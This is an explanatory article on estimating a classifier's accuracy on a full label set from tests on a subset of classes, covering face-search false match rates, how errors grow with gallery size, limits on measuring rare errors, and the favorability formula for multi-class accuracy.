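# Projecting accuracy from a subset of classes to the full label set: what research on false matches shows

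## What is being projected, and the argument behind it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a voice recording, to one of a set of classes. Its developers often have data for only some of the classes it will face in use, because data for each class costs money to collect and label. They test the program on the classes they have and use the result to estimate its accuracy on the full set. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, call this problem performance extrapolation. Engineers in biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodily features, have measured for decades how errors grow with the number of people in a database. Statisticians have worked out conditions under which accuracy on a few classes predicts accuracy on many.

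For example, a company might test a face search program by storing one photograph of each of 1,000 people and then searching with a second photograph of 500 of them. If the program ranks the right person first in 480 searches, its accuracy is 96 percent. If the company then sells the program to a police force with a database of a million people, each search will have 999,999 possible wrong matches instead of 999. As long as the program scores each stored photograph on its own, adding people can turn a right answer into a wrong one but never the reverse, so 96 percent is at best an upper limit. The projection is an estimate of how far below 96 percent the program's accuracy will be on the police database.

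Classifiers are commonly tested on fewer classes than they will handle in use. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, describe a mild case in which developers plan a face recognition system for 10,000 people but can collect data on only 1,000 at the start. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), research benchmarks typically contain thousands of people, while working systems hold millions to billions; India's Aadhaar identity system covers more than 1.4 billion.

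Accuracy can fall sharply as the number of wrong candidates grows. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) tested algorithms that found the right face more than 95 percent of the time among about ten wrong ones. Against a million wrong faces, the rate fell to between 35 and 75 percent, depending on the algorithm. Current systems do far better on reasonable photographs. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports searches for Grother's own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked it first even when searching with a photograph in full profile, though this is only one man's face and some of his harder photographs still missed. With poor images, accuracy still falls as the database grows. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* reports searches with surveillance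 video in which enlarging the database from 202 people to 10,202 reduced the share that ranked the right person first from 62.0 to 48.4 percent. The usual explanation is that a larger crowd is more likely to contain a strong lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarizes work by Pangelinan and colleagues in which a growing database raised the scores of wrong people and left the scores of right people about the same.

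The same question arises for other image classifiers, with categories in place of people. If a classifier is tested on 100 of the 10,000 categories it will have to tell apart, a photograph of a husky could be assigned to any of 99 wrong categories in the test and 9,999 in use. The number of categories tested often depends on how the dataset was built rather than on how many kinds of object there are. Zheng and colleagues give the example of Caltech-256, an image collection whose builders pooled keywords proposed by students and then gathered matching pictures from the web.

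### The terms, in one worked test

The label set is all the classes a system can choose from. The image classifier above has a label set of 100 classes in the test and 10,000 in use. In a face search, the label set is the gallery, the enrolled people a search compares against, and the gallery's size N corresponds to the number of classes. A probe is the image or item that the system searches for or classifies. A distractor is a wrong person or class among the candidates, so if the person in the probe is in a gallery of 1,000 people, the other 999 are distractors.

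The system gives every candidate a similarity score and ranks them. Closed-set accuracy is the share of searches in which the right answer ranks first, given that it is always among the candidates. In the company's test, the system was right in 480 of 500 searches, or 96 percent.

Police often search for people who are not in their database. A search in which the right answer may be missing is called an open-set search. If a program always returns its best candidate, it will return the wrong person whenever the right one is missing. Operators therefore set a threshold, a minimum score below which the system returns nobody. A threshold introduces new kinds of error, and ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, defines a rate for each.

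The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Suppose the testers search for each of 1,000 strangers in the gallery of 1,000, making a million comparisons between different people. If ten of those comparisons score above the threshold, the FMR is 0.001 percent.

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return someone above the threshold. Because it counts searches rather than comparisons, it depends on how the false matches are spread across searches. If the ten false matches came from ten of the 1,000 strangers searched, the FPIR is 1 percent. If all ten came from one stranger with a very common sort of face, the FPIR is 0.1 percent, although the FMR is the same.

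The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return them. The company's system ranked someone else first in 20 of its 500 searches. Suppose that in ten more, the right person ranked first but scored below the threshold. If the system returns only its top candidate, it missed the right person in 30 of 500 searches, an FNIR of 6 percent, although its closed-set accuracy is still 96 percent.

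FMR describes a single pair of photographs and FPIR describes a whole search, so developers who quote one in place of the other can badly mislead a buyer. In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, Friedman, Djanian and colleagues (2019) simulated a weak biometric system and enlarged its gallery from 1,000 people to 64,000. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from about 58 percent to below 15 percent, while error rates for single pairs did not change systematically. At the company's own FMR of 0.001 percent, a search for someone who isn't in a gallery of a million people produces ten false matches on average. Under the binomial formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, which treats the comparisons as independent, at least one false match is almost certain, so a system with a 1 percent FPIR in the laboratory would return somebody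 in nearly every such search.

An operator can raise the threshold to bring false positives back down, but the system will then miss more of the people who are enrolled. In the surveillance experiment from *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, the FNIR rose from 53.9 to 62.0 percent as the gallery grew and the FPIR was held constant. Some police searches use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, for example the best eight, and an investigator looks through them. Every search for a person who isn't enrolled then returns candidates, and ISO/IEC note that FPIR has no useful meaning for such a system. Its errors depend on what the investigator does with the candidates.

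### Two ways to test on a subset

"We tested it on a subset of the classes" can describe two different experiments. In a reduced-list test, the testers show the system photographs from 100 categories and offer only those 100 as answers. In a full-list test, they show it photographs from the same 100 categories, but the system must choose among all 10,000 categories.

A hypothetical classifier shows how much the results of reduced-list and full-list tests can differ. Suppose the 10,000 categories form 5,000 pairs of lookalikes, and the classifier is perfect except that it guesses between the two members of a pair. With all 10,000 labels available, it is right half the time. A reduced-list test uses only 100 categories, drawn at random. The chance that a category's lookalike is among the other 99 is 99/9,999, or about 1 percent, so the expected accuracy is 99.5 percent. In about six out of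 ten such tests, the draw contains no complete pair and the classifier scores 100 percent. In a full-list test with photographs from the same 100 categories, the lookalike is always available, and the classifier scores about 50 percent, as it does across all 10,000 categories.

Testing a classifier on a million pictures of the same 100 categories would measure its 100-way accuracy very precisely but leave its 10,000-way accuracy unmeasured, because the test would omit the other 9,900 categories and the errors they cause. Estimating the 10,000-way accuracy from the 100-way result requires extrapolation, using a model of how accuracy changes as categories are added. ISO/IEC accept that testers may have to extrapolate when a system will be larger than the one tested, and require them to report the model they used.

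In a full-list test, the system chooses among all the labels it will have in use, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the untested categories are as easy to recognize as the tested ones. Ordinary sampling theory can quantify that uncertainty if the testers chose the categories at random. If accuracy with the full list varies between categories with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 100 random categories, with plenty of photographs of each, has a standard error of 20/√100, or 2 points. This standard error is practically the same whether the label set has 10,000 categories or a million.

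The MegaFace experiment contains both designs. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues searched a gallery of a million faces with photographs of only 80 celebrities, 40 men and 40 women, each with more than 50 pictures available. The only uncertainty in projecting from that result to other people in a similar gallery is whether they are as easy to find as those 80. The same probes with only ten distractors made a reduced-list test, and its results gave little indication of how far accuracy would fall with a million.

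In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) measured how much blur, bad lighting and low resolution harm the face searches that police run. They searched for synthetic faces in a gallery of 167 others, a size they chose with a sample-size calculation meant to give a narrow confidence interval. That calculation treats 167 as a number of test items, but in a face search it is also the number of candidates, and the police tools the study considers offer more than 50 billion images. The system returned everyone within a fixed distance of the probe, so a miss depended only on two pictures of the same face. The false negative rates therefore probably apply to a much larger gallery, but the false positive rates do not. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition remains substantially more accurate than many traditional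 forensic methods even in the worst conditions they tried, but for false positives they have shown this only for a gallery of 167.

### The safety claim as an argument

A developer who offers a reduced-list test as evidence of safety argues roughly that the system made few errors on a small label set, that a projection from that test puts its errors on the full label set at an acceptable level, and that the system is therefore safe to use on the full set. This argument requires four premises.

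1. The test data settle how often rare close competitors occur. This fails if most people have a lookalike so uncommon that a gallery of 1,000 seldom includes one and a gallery of a million usually does.
2. The tested classes are a random sample of the deployed ones. This fails if the developer tested on whatever was easy to collect and the deployment brings in classes that resemble one another more closely.
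3. A class's score does not change when other classes join the label set. This fails if the system computes each score in relation to the other candidates, or if the developer has to retrain it for the longer list.
4. The measured average is the quantity that safety depends on. This fails if the harm comes from searches that the average leaves out, such as those for people who are not in the gallery, or from a small group whose errors barely move it.

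If rare competitors, unrepresentative classes or shifting scores are the problem, the projected accuracy is wrong. But a system may be unsafe even when the projection is exactly right, because average accuracy can be the wrong quantity to measure. A more careful projection doesn't fix this, and a developer who has worked hard on the statistics may be especially slow to notice it.

The statistical theory assumes that classes are random and scores do not change, and focuses on competition from wrong classes. It defines the favorability (C) of each test item, or probe, as the probability that the right class outscores one randomly drawn wrong class. A test with 1,000 people compares each probe with only 999 wrong people. This gives little basis for distinguishing a probe for which one wrong person in 100,000 outscores the right one from a probe for which one in ten million does. In a gallery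 of a million, however, the first will almost certainly fail and the second will usually succeed.

A full-list test makes two of the premises unnecessary, because the rare competitors are present and the scores are those the system will use. The developer must still choose the test items fairly and measure the right thing. But the developer of a face search seldom has the customer's million photographs. Developers commonly fill the gallery with faces from elsewhere instead, as the MegaFace team did with photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. ISO/IEC do not consider such background databases best practice when they come from different populations or conditions, and require testers to disclose them. The added faces make the gallery the right size, but the developer then assumes that people on Flickr resemble a suspect about as often as people in a police database do.

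## False matches when every comparison is independent

An operator can use the false match rate (FMR) and the size of a larger gallery to calculate how often searches of that gallery will produce false positives. Testers can measure the FMR on pairs of photographs without building a large gallery, so this projection takes little work. But it assumes that the comparisons within a search are independent, and it needs an FMR that is often too small to measure.

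### From one comparison to a whole search

Suppose a system searches for a stranger, someone who isn't enrolled, in a gallery of N people. It compares the stranger's photograph with each stored photograph in turn. Each comparison scores above the threshold with probability FMR and stays below it with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N stay below is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times. The search returns somebody in every other case, so:

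FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is far below 1, the result is almost exactly N × FMR. The error in this shortcut is about half the square of N × FMR. If N × FMR is 0.1, for example, the shortcut gives 10 percent and the full formula gives 9.5 percent.

The table shows how FPIR grows with gallery size at an FMR of one in a million. The last column gives the FMR needed to keep FPIR at 0.1 percent.

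| Gallery size N | Average false matches per search | FPIR | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 10 billion |

With a million people enrolled, a search for someone who isn't enrolled produces one false match on average. Because some searches produce two or more, only 63 percent produce at least one, and the rest produce none.

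The number of searches matters as well as the size of the gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides on its face recognition tests, gives the example of a casino that keeps photographs of 500 known cheats and uses an algorithm with an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is one in 2,000, so if 10,000 people visit each day, the system will wrongly flag about five of them, and the staff will have to look into each case. If several casinos pooled their lists and reached 50,000 names, the FPIR would be 4.9 percent and the same casino would have nearly 490 false alarms a day.

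The derivation assumes one comparison per enrolled person, but real galleries often hold several photographs of the same person. In the tests behind its slides, NIST used a gallery of 727,975 photographs of 349,746 people and enrolled each photograph separately, so a search involved about two comparisons per person. Using the number of people as N would then understate the FPIR. Using the number of photographs would probably overstate it, because two portraits of one person tend to resemble the same strangers.

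Comparisons are independent if a probe's false match with one enrolled person doesn't change its chance of falsely matching any other. This holds for a gallery of people drawn at random from a large population. It doesn't hold for a gallery that includes whole families, because a stranger who resembles one brother will often resemble the other. The false matches are then concentrated in fewer searches, so the FPIR is lower than the formula gives.

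The formula also uses the same FMR for every probe and every enrolled person. In practice the rate varies between people and between demographic groups. NIST has a longer version of the formula with a separate rate for each pair of groups.

The shortcut N × FMR is an upper limit on a system's FPIR even if the comparisons aren't independent, as the formula it approximates assumes they are. N × FMR is the average number of false matches per search, and averages add up with or without independence. FPIR is the share of searches with at least one false match, which can't be larger than that average. The limit holds as long as the system compares the probe with every stored photograph, N counts photographs, and the FMR is the true average for the people searched and enrolled.

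### Why error rates for pairs stay flat

Enlarging a gallery makes searches harder but doesn't change the FMR. Friedman and colleagues showed this with their simulated system and found the same pattern with real faces. Using police photographs of 13,004 people and FaceNet, a face recognition network developed at Google, they compared galleries of 1,000 to 10,000 people. As the gallery grew, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell steadily. The equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches occur at the same rate, did not change.

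Friedman and colleagues attribute this to how testers calculate error rates for pairs. The rates depend on two distributions of scores, one for pairs of photographs of the same person and one for pairs of different people. A larger gallery supplies more scores from the same two distributions, so the measurement becomes more precise, but there is no reason for the center or spread of either distribution to change.

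The outcome of a search depends on the highest score any wrong person gets. The highest of a million scores is usually above the highest of a thousand, even when all the scores come from the same distribution. Similarly, the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village, even if the average heights are equal.

The simulated system could recover its original identification rate with more measurements of each person. The number needed rose by about the same amount each time the gallery doubled. According to the formula, the FMR has to halve with each doubling to keep the number of false positives level. This would explain the constant increase in measurements if each additional independent measurement cuts the FMR by roughly the same fraction.

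### The price of holding false positives down

Operators can rarely add measurements to a system they have already bought. They usually choose a threshold that gives an acceptable FPIR, for instance one that produces no more candidates than their staff can review. When the gallery grows, they have to raise the threshold until the FMR is about the target FPIR divided by the gallery size N, which also increases misses.

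The increase in missed matches depends on how far the scores for the same person lie above the scores for different people. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and averages 7.5 standard deviations apart. With 1,000 people enrolled, an FPIR of 0.1 percent requires an FMR of one in a million. This puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average for different people, and the system misses 0.3 percent of enrolled people. With a million enrolled, the same FPIR requires an FMR of one in a billion. The threshold rises by only 1.25 standard deviations, but the system misses 6.7 percent of enrolled people.

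Testers can roughly estimate this rise in misses without a larger gallery. Under the formula, holding FPIR constant in a gallery ten times larger takes the same threshold as cutting FPIR to a tenth in the present gallery. NIST (2026) reports miss rates at both FPIR levels for an iris-recognition algorithm with 500,000 people enrolled. With a single eye, cutting FPIR from 1 to 0.1 percent raised the share of misses from 1.2 to 11.3 percent. With both eyes, misses rose only from 0.51 to 0.61 percent, a change not much larger than the margin of error. If this algorithm follows the formula, a gallery ten times larger would make the single-eye version miss about nine times as many people at a fixed FPIR of 1 percent and would hardly affect the two-eye version.

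NIST also measured the two-eye version directly, in galleries of 10,000 to 500,000 people, and cautions that some of the apparent trends may be random variation. One would expect this if the true effect is small.

A few years ago, limiting false positives made face search miss many more matches than it does now. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested 127 algorithms, some of them on a gallery of 12 million people photographed by the police. An algorithm from Microsoft ranked the right person first in all but 0.45 percent of searches. With a threshold that held FPIR to 0.1 percent, it missed the right person in 15.8 percent. If the algorithm followed the formula, that threshold corresponded to an FMR of about one in 12 billion. Most of the people it missed still ranked first, but their scores were too low to distinguish them from false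 positives. Grother and colleagues attribute such misses to poor photographs, aging and lookalikes.

Their results for different gallery sizes are harder to interpret. At an FPIR of 0.1 percent, an algorithm from the company Yitu missed 12.4 percent of people in the gallery of 12 million and 1.6 percent in a gallery of 1.6 million. But the smaller gallery came from a repeat of a 2013 test, so the photographs may account for part of the difference.

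Newer algorithms miss considerably fewer people at strict thresholds. NEC's *NIST Validation*, the Japanese company's page on its own test results, reports that its algorithm missed 0.17 percent of people at an FPIR of 0.1 percent in NIST's 2022 test with police portraits, and 1.2 percent when the images came from webcams. When misses are this rare at a strict threshold, operators have more room to raise it again as the gallery grows, though less with poor images than with good ones.

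Both error rates depend on the gallery size and the threshold, so neither means much unless those are reported too. ISO/IEC writes the rates as FPIR(N, T) and FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the gallery size, T is the threshold, and R is the lowest rank at which the right person still counts as found. A vendor who quotes an FPIR without N omits the number that a buyer with a larger gallery needs most.

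### Algorithms that keep FPIR level

According to NIST, most algorithms search by making N separate comparisons and sorting the scores. The formula applies to these algorithms, but a "significant minority" search differently. Some of that minority adjust their scores so that FPIR stays about the same regardless of gallery size, without a change to the threshold.

One way to do this is to judge each score against the other scores from the same search. NIST illustrates such an adjustment, called score normalization, with an invented search of 13 people. The three highest scores are 9.810, 6.626 and 6.023 before the adjustment, and 10.000, 5.026 and 4.823 after it. With a threshold of 6, the system returns three people before the adjustment and one after it.

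In a simple model, a system can keep its FPIR the same at every gallery size by returning its best candidate only when that candidate leads the second best by a fixed margin. Suppose that scores for different people follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of comparisons that score above t is e^−t. In a search for a stranger, the highest and second-highest scores both rise with the logarithm of N, but the gap between them has the same distribution at every gallery size, and the probability that it exceeds g is e^−g. A system that requires a lead of more than 4.6 will therefore have an FPIR of 1 percent in a gallery of 1,000 or a million.

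Wrong people still compete with the right person after the adjustment. In this model, the right person's score has to exceed the best wrong score by 4.6, and the best wrong score is about 6.9 higher in a gallery of a million than in a gallery of 1,000. The system will therefore miss some people in the large gallery whom it would have found in the small one. The software has in effect raised its own threshold, so the larger gallery increases misses instead of false positives. A buyer who sees an FPIR that stays level as the gallery grows should ask for the FNIR at the same gallery sizes.

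An algorithm can keep its FPIR level without missing many people. NIST gives an algorithm from the Chinese company SenseTime and one from NEC as its examples of the two kinds of behavior. The NEC algorithm is apparently the one whose FPIR doesn't grow as the formula predicts, and it missed only 0.17 percent of people in 2022.

Other systems speed up searches by organizing the gallery beforehand into a graph or an index, then following it towards the most similar faces instead of comparing the probe with everyone. Skipping the dissimilar faces can't reduce false matches much, because those faces would have scored low anyway. But NIST notes that the score in such systems often depends on the whole gallery, not just on the two photographs, which makes it harder to interpret.

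For all these systems, an FMR measured on pairs is a poor guide to FPIR. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, its page of results on differences between groups, says that separate search tests are necessary. A developer can run a basic check with a modest amount of data by searching for the same strangers in a gallery of 1,000 and then in one of 10,000, at the same threshold. If FPIR is low and rises about tenfold, the system fits the formula. If FPIR hardly changes, the system is probably adjusting its scores, and the developer has no formula for extending the result from 10,000 people to a million.

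### How small a false match rate a test can establish

For systems that do follow the formula, the difficulty is measuring a sufficiently small FMR. Testers often find no false matches, but this doesn't mean that the FMR is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no false match in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after a test without a false match, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the FMR is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of 3. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) gives the example of 300 independent trials without an error, which show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is 1 percent or less.

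A test with no false matches is weak evidence about a large gallery. The probability that n comparisons all stay below the threshold is the same whether they are n test pairs or one search of a gallery of n people. A test of n comparisons with no false matches therefore shows only that the FPIR in a gallery of n people is at most 95 percent. To show that it is at most 1 percent, testers need about 300 times as many comparisons as the gallery has people.

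Comparing everyone with everyone else helps a great deal, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. A test on 1,000 people yields 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If none of them produces a false match and all are independent, the FMR is at most six in a million. That limit keeps FPIR at or below 0.6 percent in a gallery of 1,000 people, but it guarantees an FPIR below 1 percent only up to about 1,700 people. In a gallery of a million, an FMR of six in a million would give an FPIR of 99.75 percent. So a company that ran half a million comparisons without a false match still couldn't rule out that nearly every search for a stranger in the police database would return somebody.

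To show an FPIR of at most 1 percent in a gallery of a million, the company would need about 300 million comparisons without a false match, which is the number of pairs among 24,500 people. It would need even more data to measure the FMR rather than just put an upper limit on it. Under a common guideline, which Mansfield and Wayman call the rule of 30, testers must observe at least 30 errors to be 90 percent confident that the true rate is within 30 percent of the observed one. For an FMR of one in a billion, that takes 30 billion comparisons, the number of pairs among about 245,000 people.

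All these calculations treat the pairs as independent, but they aren't, because each person in a test on 1,000 people appears in 999 of them. Strict independence would require that each person appear in only one pair. As Mansfield and Wayman point out, n people would then supply only n/2 comparisons between different people. From 1,000 people the company would get 500 comparisons and an upper limit of 0.6 percent for the FMR, about a thousand times higher than the limit from all pairs. Meeting the target for a gallery of a million this way would take 600 million people.

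Mansfield and Wayman do not recommend discarding the extra pairs, citing earlier work in which using all the pairs reduced the uncertainty even though the pairs were not independent. But they warn that the rules of 3 and 30 are too optimistic for biometrics, because the rules assume a single source of variation, and people differ in how often they cause errors.

An invented case shows how misleading the limit from all pairs can be. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a very common sort of face and falsely matches 1 percent of everybody else, and that no other false matches occur. The average FMR is then about 20 in a million, more than three times the limit of six in a million. A test of 1,000 people would produce no false matches 37 percent of the time, because that is how often the sample would include nobody with such a face. If the 499,500 pairs were independent, a test with this FMR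 would produce no false matches only about once in 22,000 attempts. After a test with no false matches, the company would report an upper limit that is too low, and in a gallery of a million almost every search for a stranger would return somebody.

An annex to the ISO/IEC standard also limits the rule of 3 to independent, identically distributed comparisons. The standard covers the variance of an observed FMR separately. One method it lists is the bootstrap, in which testers repeatedly draw new samples from their own data and see how much the result varies. A bootstrap can account for people who appear in more than one comparison if testers resample people rather than pairs. But it doesn't help when a test finds no false matches, because every new sample will also have none.

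Testers can learn more from the scores than from a count of false matches, because a count ignores pairs that score just below the threshold. iTeh Standards' *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* describes a standard for estimating rare false match rates with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In such methods, testers fit a curve to the highest scores from comparisons between different people and use it to estimate how often a score would pass a threshold that no pair in the test reached. This needs far fewer comparisons than waiting for false matches, but it assumes that the curve still fits scores above the highest one observed.

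That assumption is doubtful when the large gallery contains a kind of lookalike that the test didn't, most clearly identical twins. A random sample of 1,000 people from a large country will hardly ever include both members of a pair of twins, so scores from the sample give no information about them. Mansfield and Wayman tell testers to leave genetically identical pairs out of the FMR because scores for those pairs follow a different distribution. A gallery that covers a whole population will include many twins, and a search for someone whose twin is enrolled can return the twin even if the measured FMR is correct.

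## Accuracy as an average over easy and hard items

The binomial formula for FPIR ignores differences between probes. The correct person may score higher than a million wrong people when the probe is a sharp portrait of an unusual face, but lower than one wrong person in ten when it is a blurred picture of an ordinary face. Statisticians account for such differences by calculating the chance of success for each probe separately and then averaging.

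### One item against many classes

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a husky a higher score for "husky" than for 99 percent of all other categories. The photograph's favorability C, its chance of beating one randomly drawn wrong class, is 0.99. If the label set contains "husky" and one wrong category drawn at random, the classifier is right with probability 0.99. With two wrong categories, "husky" has to beat both, and the probability is 0.99 × 0.99. A label set of k classes contains k − 1 wrong ones, so the probability is 0.99^(k−1). The accuracy to expect over all test items is the average of these probabilities:

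expected accuracy with k classes = average of C^(k−1)

The comparisons are independent for a given photograph but not over the whole test, because a photograph that loses to one wrong category is probably difficult and so more likely to lose to the next. The formula allows for this by taking the power for each photograph before averaging over photographs.

An item with favorability C has an even chance of being classified correctly against about 0.7/(1 − C) wrong classes. This number is 69 for an item with a favorability of 0.99, and about 690,000 for an item that loses to only one wrong class in a million.

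Zheng and colleagues use a classifier with a single measurement to show how favorability varies. The classes' typical readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7, and the classifier picks the class whose typical reading is closest to the item's. Two items can each lie 0.5 away from the typical reading of their own class and still differ in favorability. If an item's reading is 0, where classes are crowded, about 52 percent of wrong classes lie closer to it than the correct class does, so its favorability is 0.48. If the reading is 2, where classes are sparse, only 1.6 percent lie closer, so its favorability is 0.984. With ten classes, the classifier gets the item in the sparse region right 87 percent of the time and the item in the crowded region right about 0.1 percent of the time.

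### Two classifiers that tie on two classes

With two classes, expected accuracy is the average favorability. Classifiers with the same average can have very different accuracies when there are more classes. Suppose a uniform classifier has a favorability of 0.99 on every item, while a split classifier has a favorability of 1 on 98 percent of items and 0.5 on the other 2 percent. Both have a two-class accuracy of 99 percent.

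| Classes k | Uniform classifier | Split classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 91% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98% |

For the uniform classifier, on every item, one wrong class in 100 outscores the right one, so a label set of 1,000 contains about ten such classes and almost always at least one. The split classifier gets nearly all its hard items wrong once there are ten classes, since the chance that none of the nine wrong classes outscores the right one is 0.5^9, or about 0.2 percent. Adding more classes barely lowers its accuracy further, because no wrong class outscores the right one on the other 98 percent of items.

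At 1,000 classes the uniform classifier does worse than guessing, which is right 0.1 percent of the time. Guessing gives the right class the same chance of ranking first as any other class, while the uniform classifier always ranks 1 percent of all classes above the right one.

When classes are equally common, the best possible rule picks the class most likely to produce the item. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016) prove in *How many faces can be recognized?* that under this rule high favorabilities are always at least as common as low ones, because a class with a higher score is also more likely to be the true one. This rules out the uniform classifier but still allows a wide range of accuracies. An optimal classifier with a two-class accuracy of 99 percent could have an accuracy of anything from about 5 to 98 percent at 1,000 classes. Its accuracy would be near 5 percent if the favorabilities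 were spread evenly between 0.98 and 1, and near 98 percent if it were certain about 98 percent of items and guessed on the rest.

For classifiers in general, the same paper proves that any distribution of favorabilities is possible. A classifier's accuracy on pairs of classes alone is therefore not enough to work out its accuracy on 1,000 classes.

The formula also explains why accuracy curves tend to flatten. Each added class multiplies an item's chance of success by C, so the chance decays exponentially, and fastest for the hardest items. Once the classifier is getting those wrong, the items it still gets right are easier and the decline slows. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* summarizes measurements by Vareto and colleagues in galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly with the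 logarithm of gallery size, by about the same number of percentage points per doubling. If every probe had been equally hard, each doubling would have squared the accuracy. A steady loss per doubling requires a wide spread of favorabilities, with roughly as many probes that lose to one wrong person in 50,000 as probes that lose to one in 2,000.

### Where the formula comes from and when it holds

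The formula comes from research on reading images from brain scans. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) scanned two team members looking at 1,750 photographs. They used the scans to model how each small volume of the visual cortex responds to an image. Then they showed each person 120 new photographs. A program predicted the brain activity each new photograph would cause and, for each scan, chose the photograph whose prediction correlated best with the measured activity. It correctly identified 110 photographs for one person and 86 for the other. Random guessing would get about one right.

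To estimate how the program would do with far more photographs to choose from, Kay and colleagues assembled a library of 999 others and counted, for each scan, how many scored higher than the right photograph. From that count they could calculate the chance of success in any random set of up to 1,000. For larger sets, they smoothed the 999 wrong scores into a continuous curve and measured the share h of the curve above the right score. The chance of success in a set of s photographs was then (1 − h)^(s−1), which they averaged over all scans. Since 1 − h is an estimate of favorability, this is the formula above. They checked it against measured performance with six million photographs, though how far such projections can be trusted in general is a separate question.

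Kay and colleagues described the method only briefly. About a decade later, Zheng and colleagues set out the conditions under which the formula is exact. The classes in both the small and the large label set must be independent random draws from the same population, though the small set may be part of the large one. Each class in the label set must also count equally in the test. The formula then gives the average accuracy over all the label sets that could have been drawn, so a particular label set may be easier or harder than the average.

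The classifier must be marginal, meaning that its score for a class doesn't depend on which other classes are in the label set. A face search is marginal if a fixed network converts each photograph into a list of numbers and the program scores two photographs by the distance between their lists. Many classifiers aren't marginal, including neural networks that learn all their classes together. Finally, no two classes may have the same score for an item, which a developer can ensure by breaking ties at random.

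The proof replaces each class's score for a given photograph with its rank, meaning the share of classes in the population that it outscores. The right class's share is the favorability C. A randomly drawn wrong class's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed, just as a randomly chosen adult is equally likely to be at any percentile of height. With k classes, the right class scores highest if the shares of all k − 1 wrong classes fall below C. These shares are independent and each falls below C with probability C, so all of them do with probability C^(k−1). Averaging over items completes the proof.

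Zheng and colleagues also write the result in terms of D(u), the share of items whose favorability is at most u:

expected accuracy with k classes = 1 − (k − 1) ∫ D(u) u^(k−2) du

The integral, taken from 0 to 1 and multiplied by k − 1, is the expected error rate. The best of the k − 1 wrong classes falls at some point u between 0 and 1, with probability density (k − 1)u^(k−2). The classifier fails on the items whose favorability is below u, and their share is D(u). The error rate is the average of D(u) over the possible values of u, weighted by this density. Accuracy with k classes is the average of favorability raised to the power k − 1, which statisticians call the (k−1)th moment of favorability.

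D(u) describes the classifier and the population of classes, so it doesn't change with the size of the label set. Only the likely position of the best wrong class does. With 1,000 classes, that position is almost always above 0.99, where D(u) is 1 for the uniform classifier and 0.02 for the split classifier. These values match their error rates at 1,000 classes to within a fraction of a percentage point. With a million classes, the best wrong class is almost always above 0.99999, so accuracy depends on a tiny part of the curve.

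Slavutsky and Benjamini express the same result as a variant of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For an ordinary ROC curve, a tester picks one class and lowers the score threshold, plotting the share of that class's items that score above it against the share of all other items that do. Their reversed ROC swaps the roles of items and classes. It takes one item and plots whether its right class scores above the threshold against the share of wrong classes that do. A single item's curve stays at 0 until the share of wrong classes above the threshold reaches 1 − C, then jumps to 1. Averaging over many items gives a smoother curve.

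The height of the average curve at u is the share of items whose favorability is greater than 1 − u, so D(u) equals 1 minus the height at 1 − u. The area under the curve is the two-class accuracy. For the uniform classifier, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0.01. For the split classifier, it starts at 0.98 and jumps to 1 at u = 0.5. The area under both curves is 0.99, but they differ at the far left, which determines accuracy on large label sets.

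### Why assuming equal difficulty underestimates accuracy

A developer who knows only the average favorability might treat every item as if it had that value, and project accuracy as the average raised to the power k − 1. If the classes are a random sample, this projection can be too low but never too high. The reason is Jensen's inequality, a theorem about functions whose graphs curve upward. For such a function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The graph of C^(k−1) curves upward when k is greater than 2, so:

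average of C^(k−1) ≥ (average of C)^(k−1)

If two items have favorabilities of 1 and 0.98, the average is 0.99. With 1,000 classes, the classifier always gets the easy item right and practically never gets the hard one right, so its accuracy is 50 percent. Projecting from the average favorability gives 0.004 percent.

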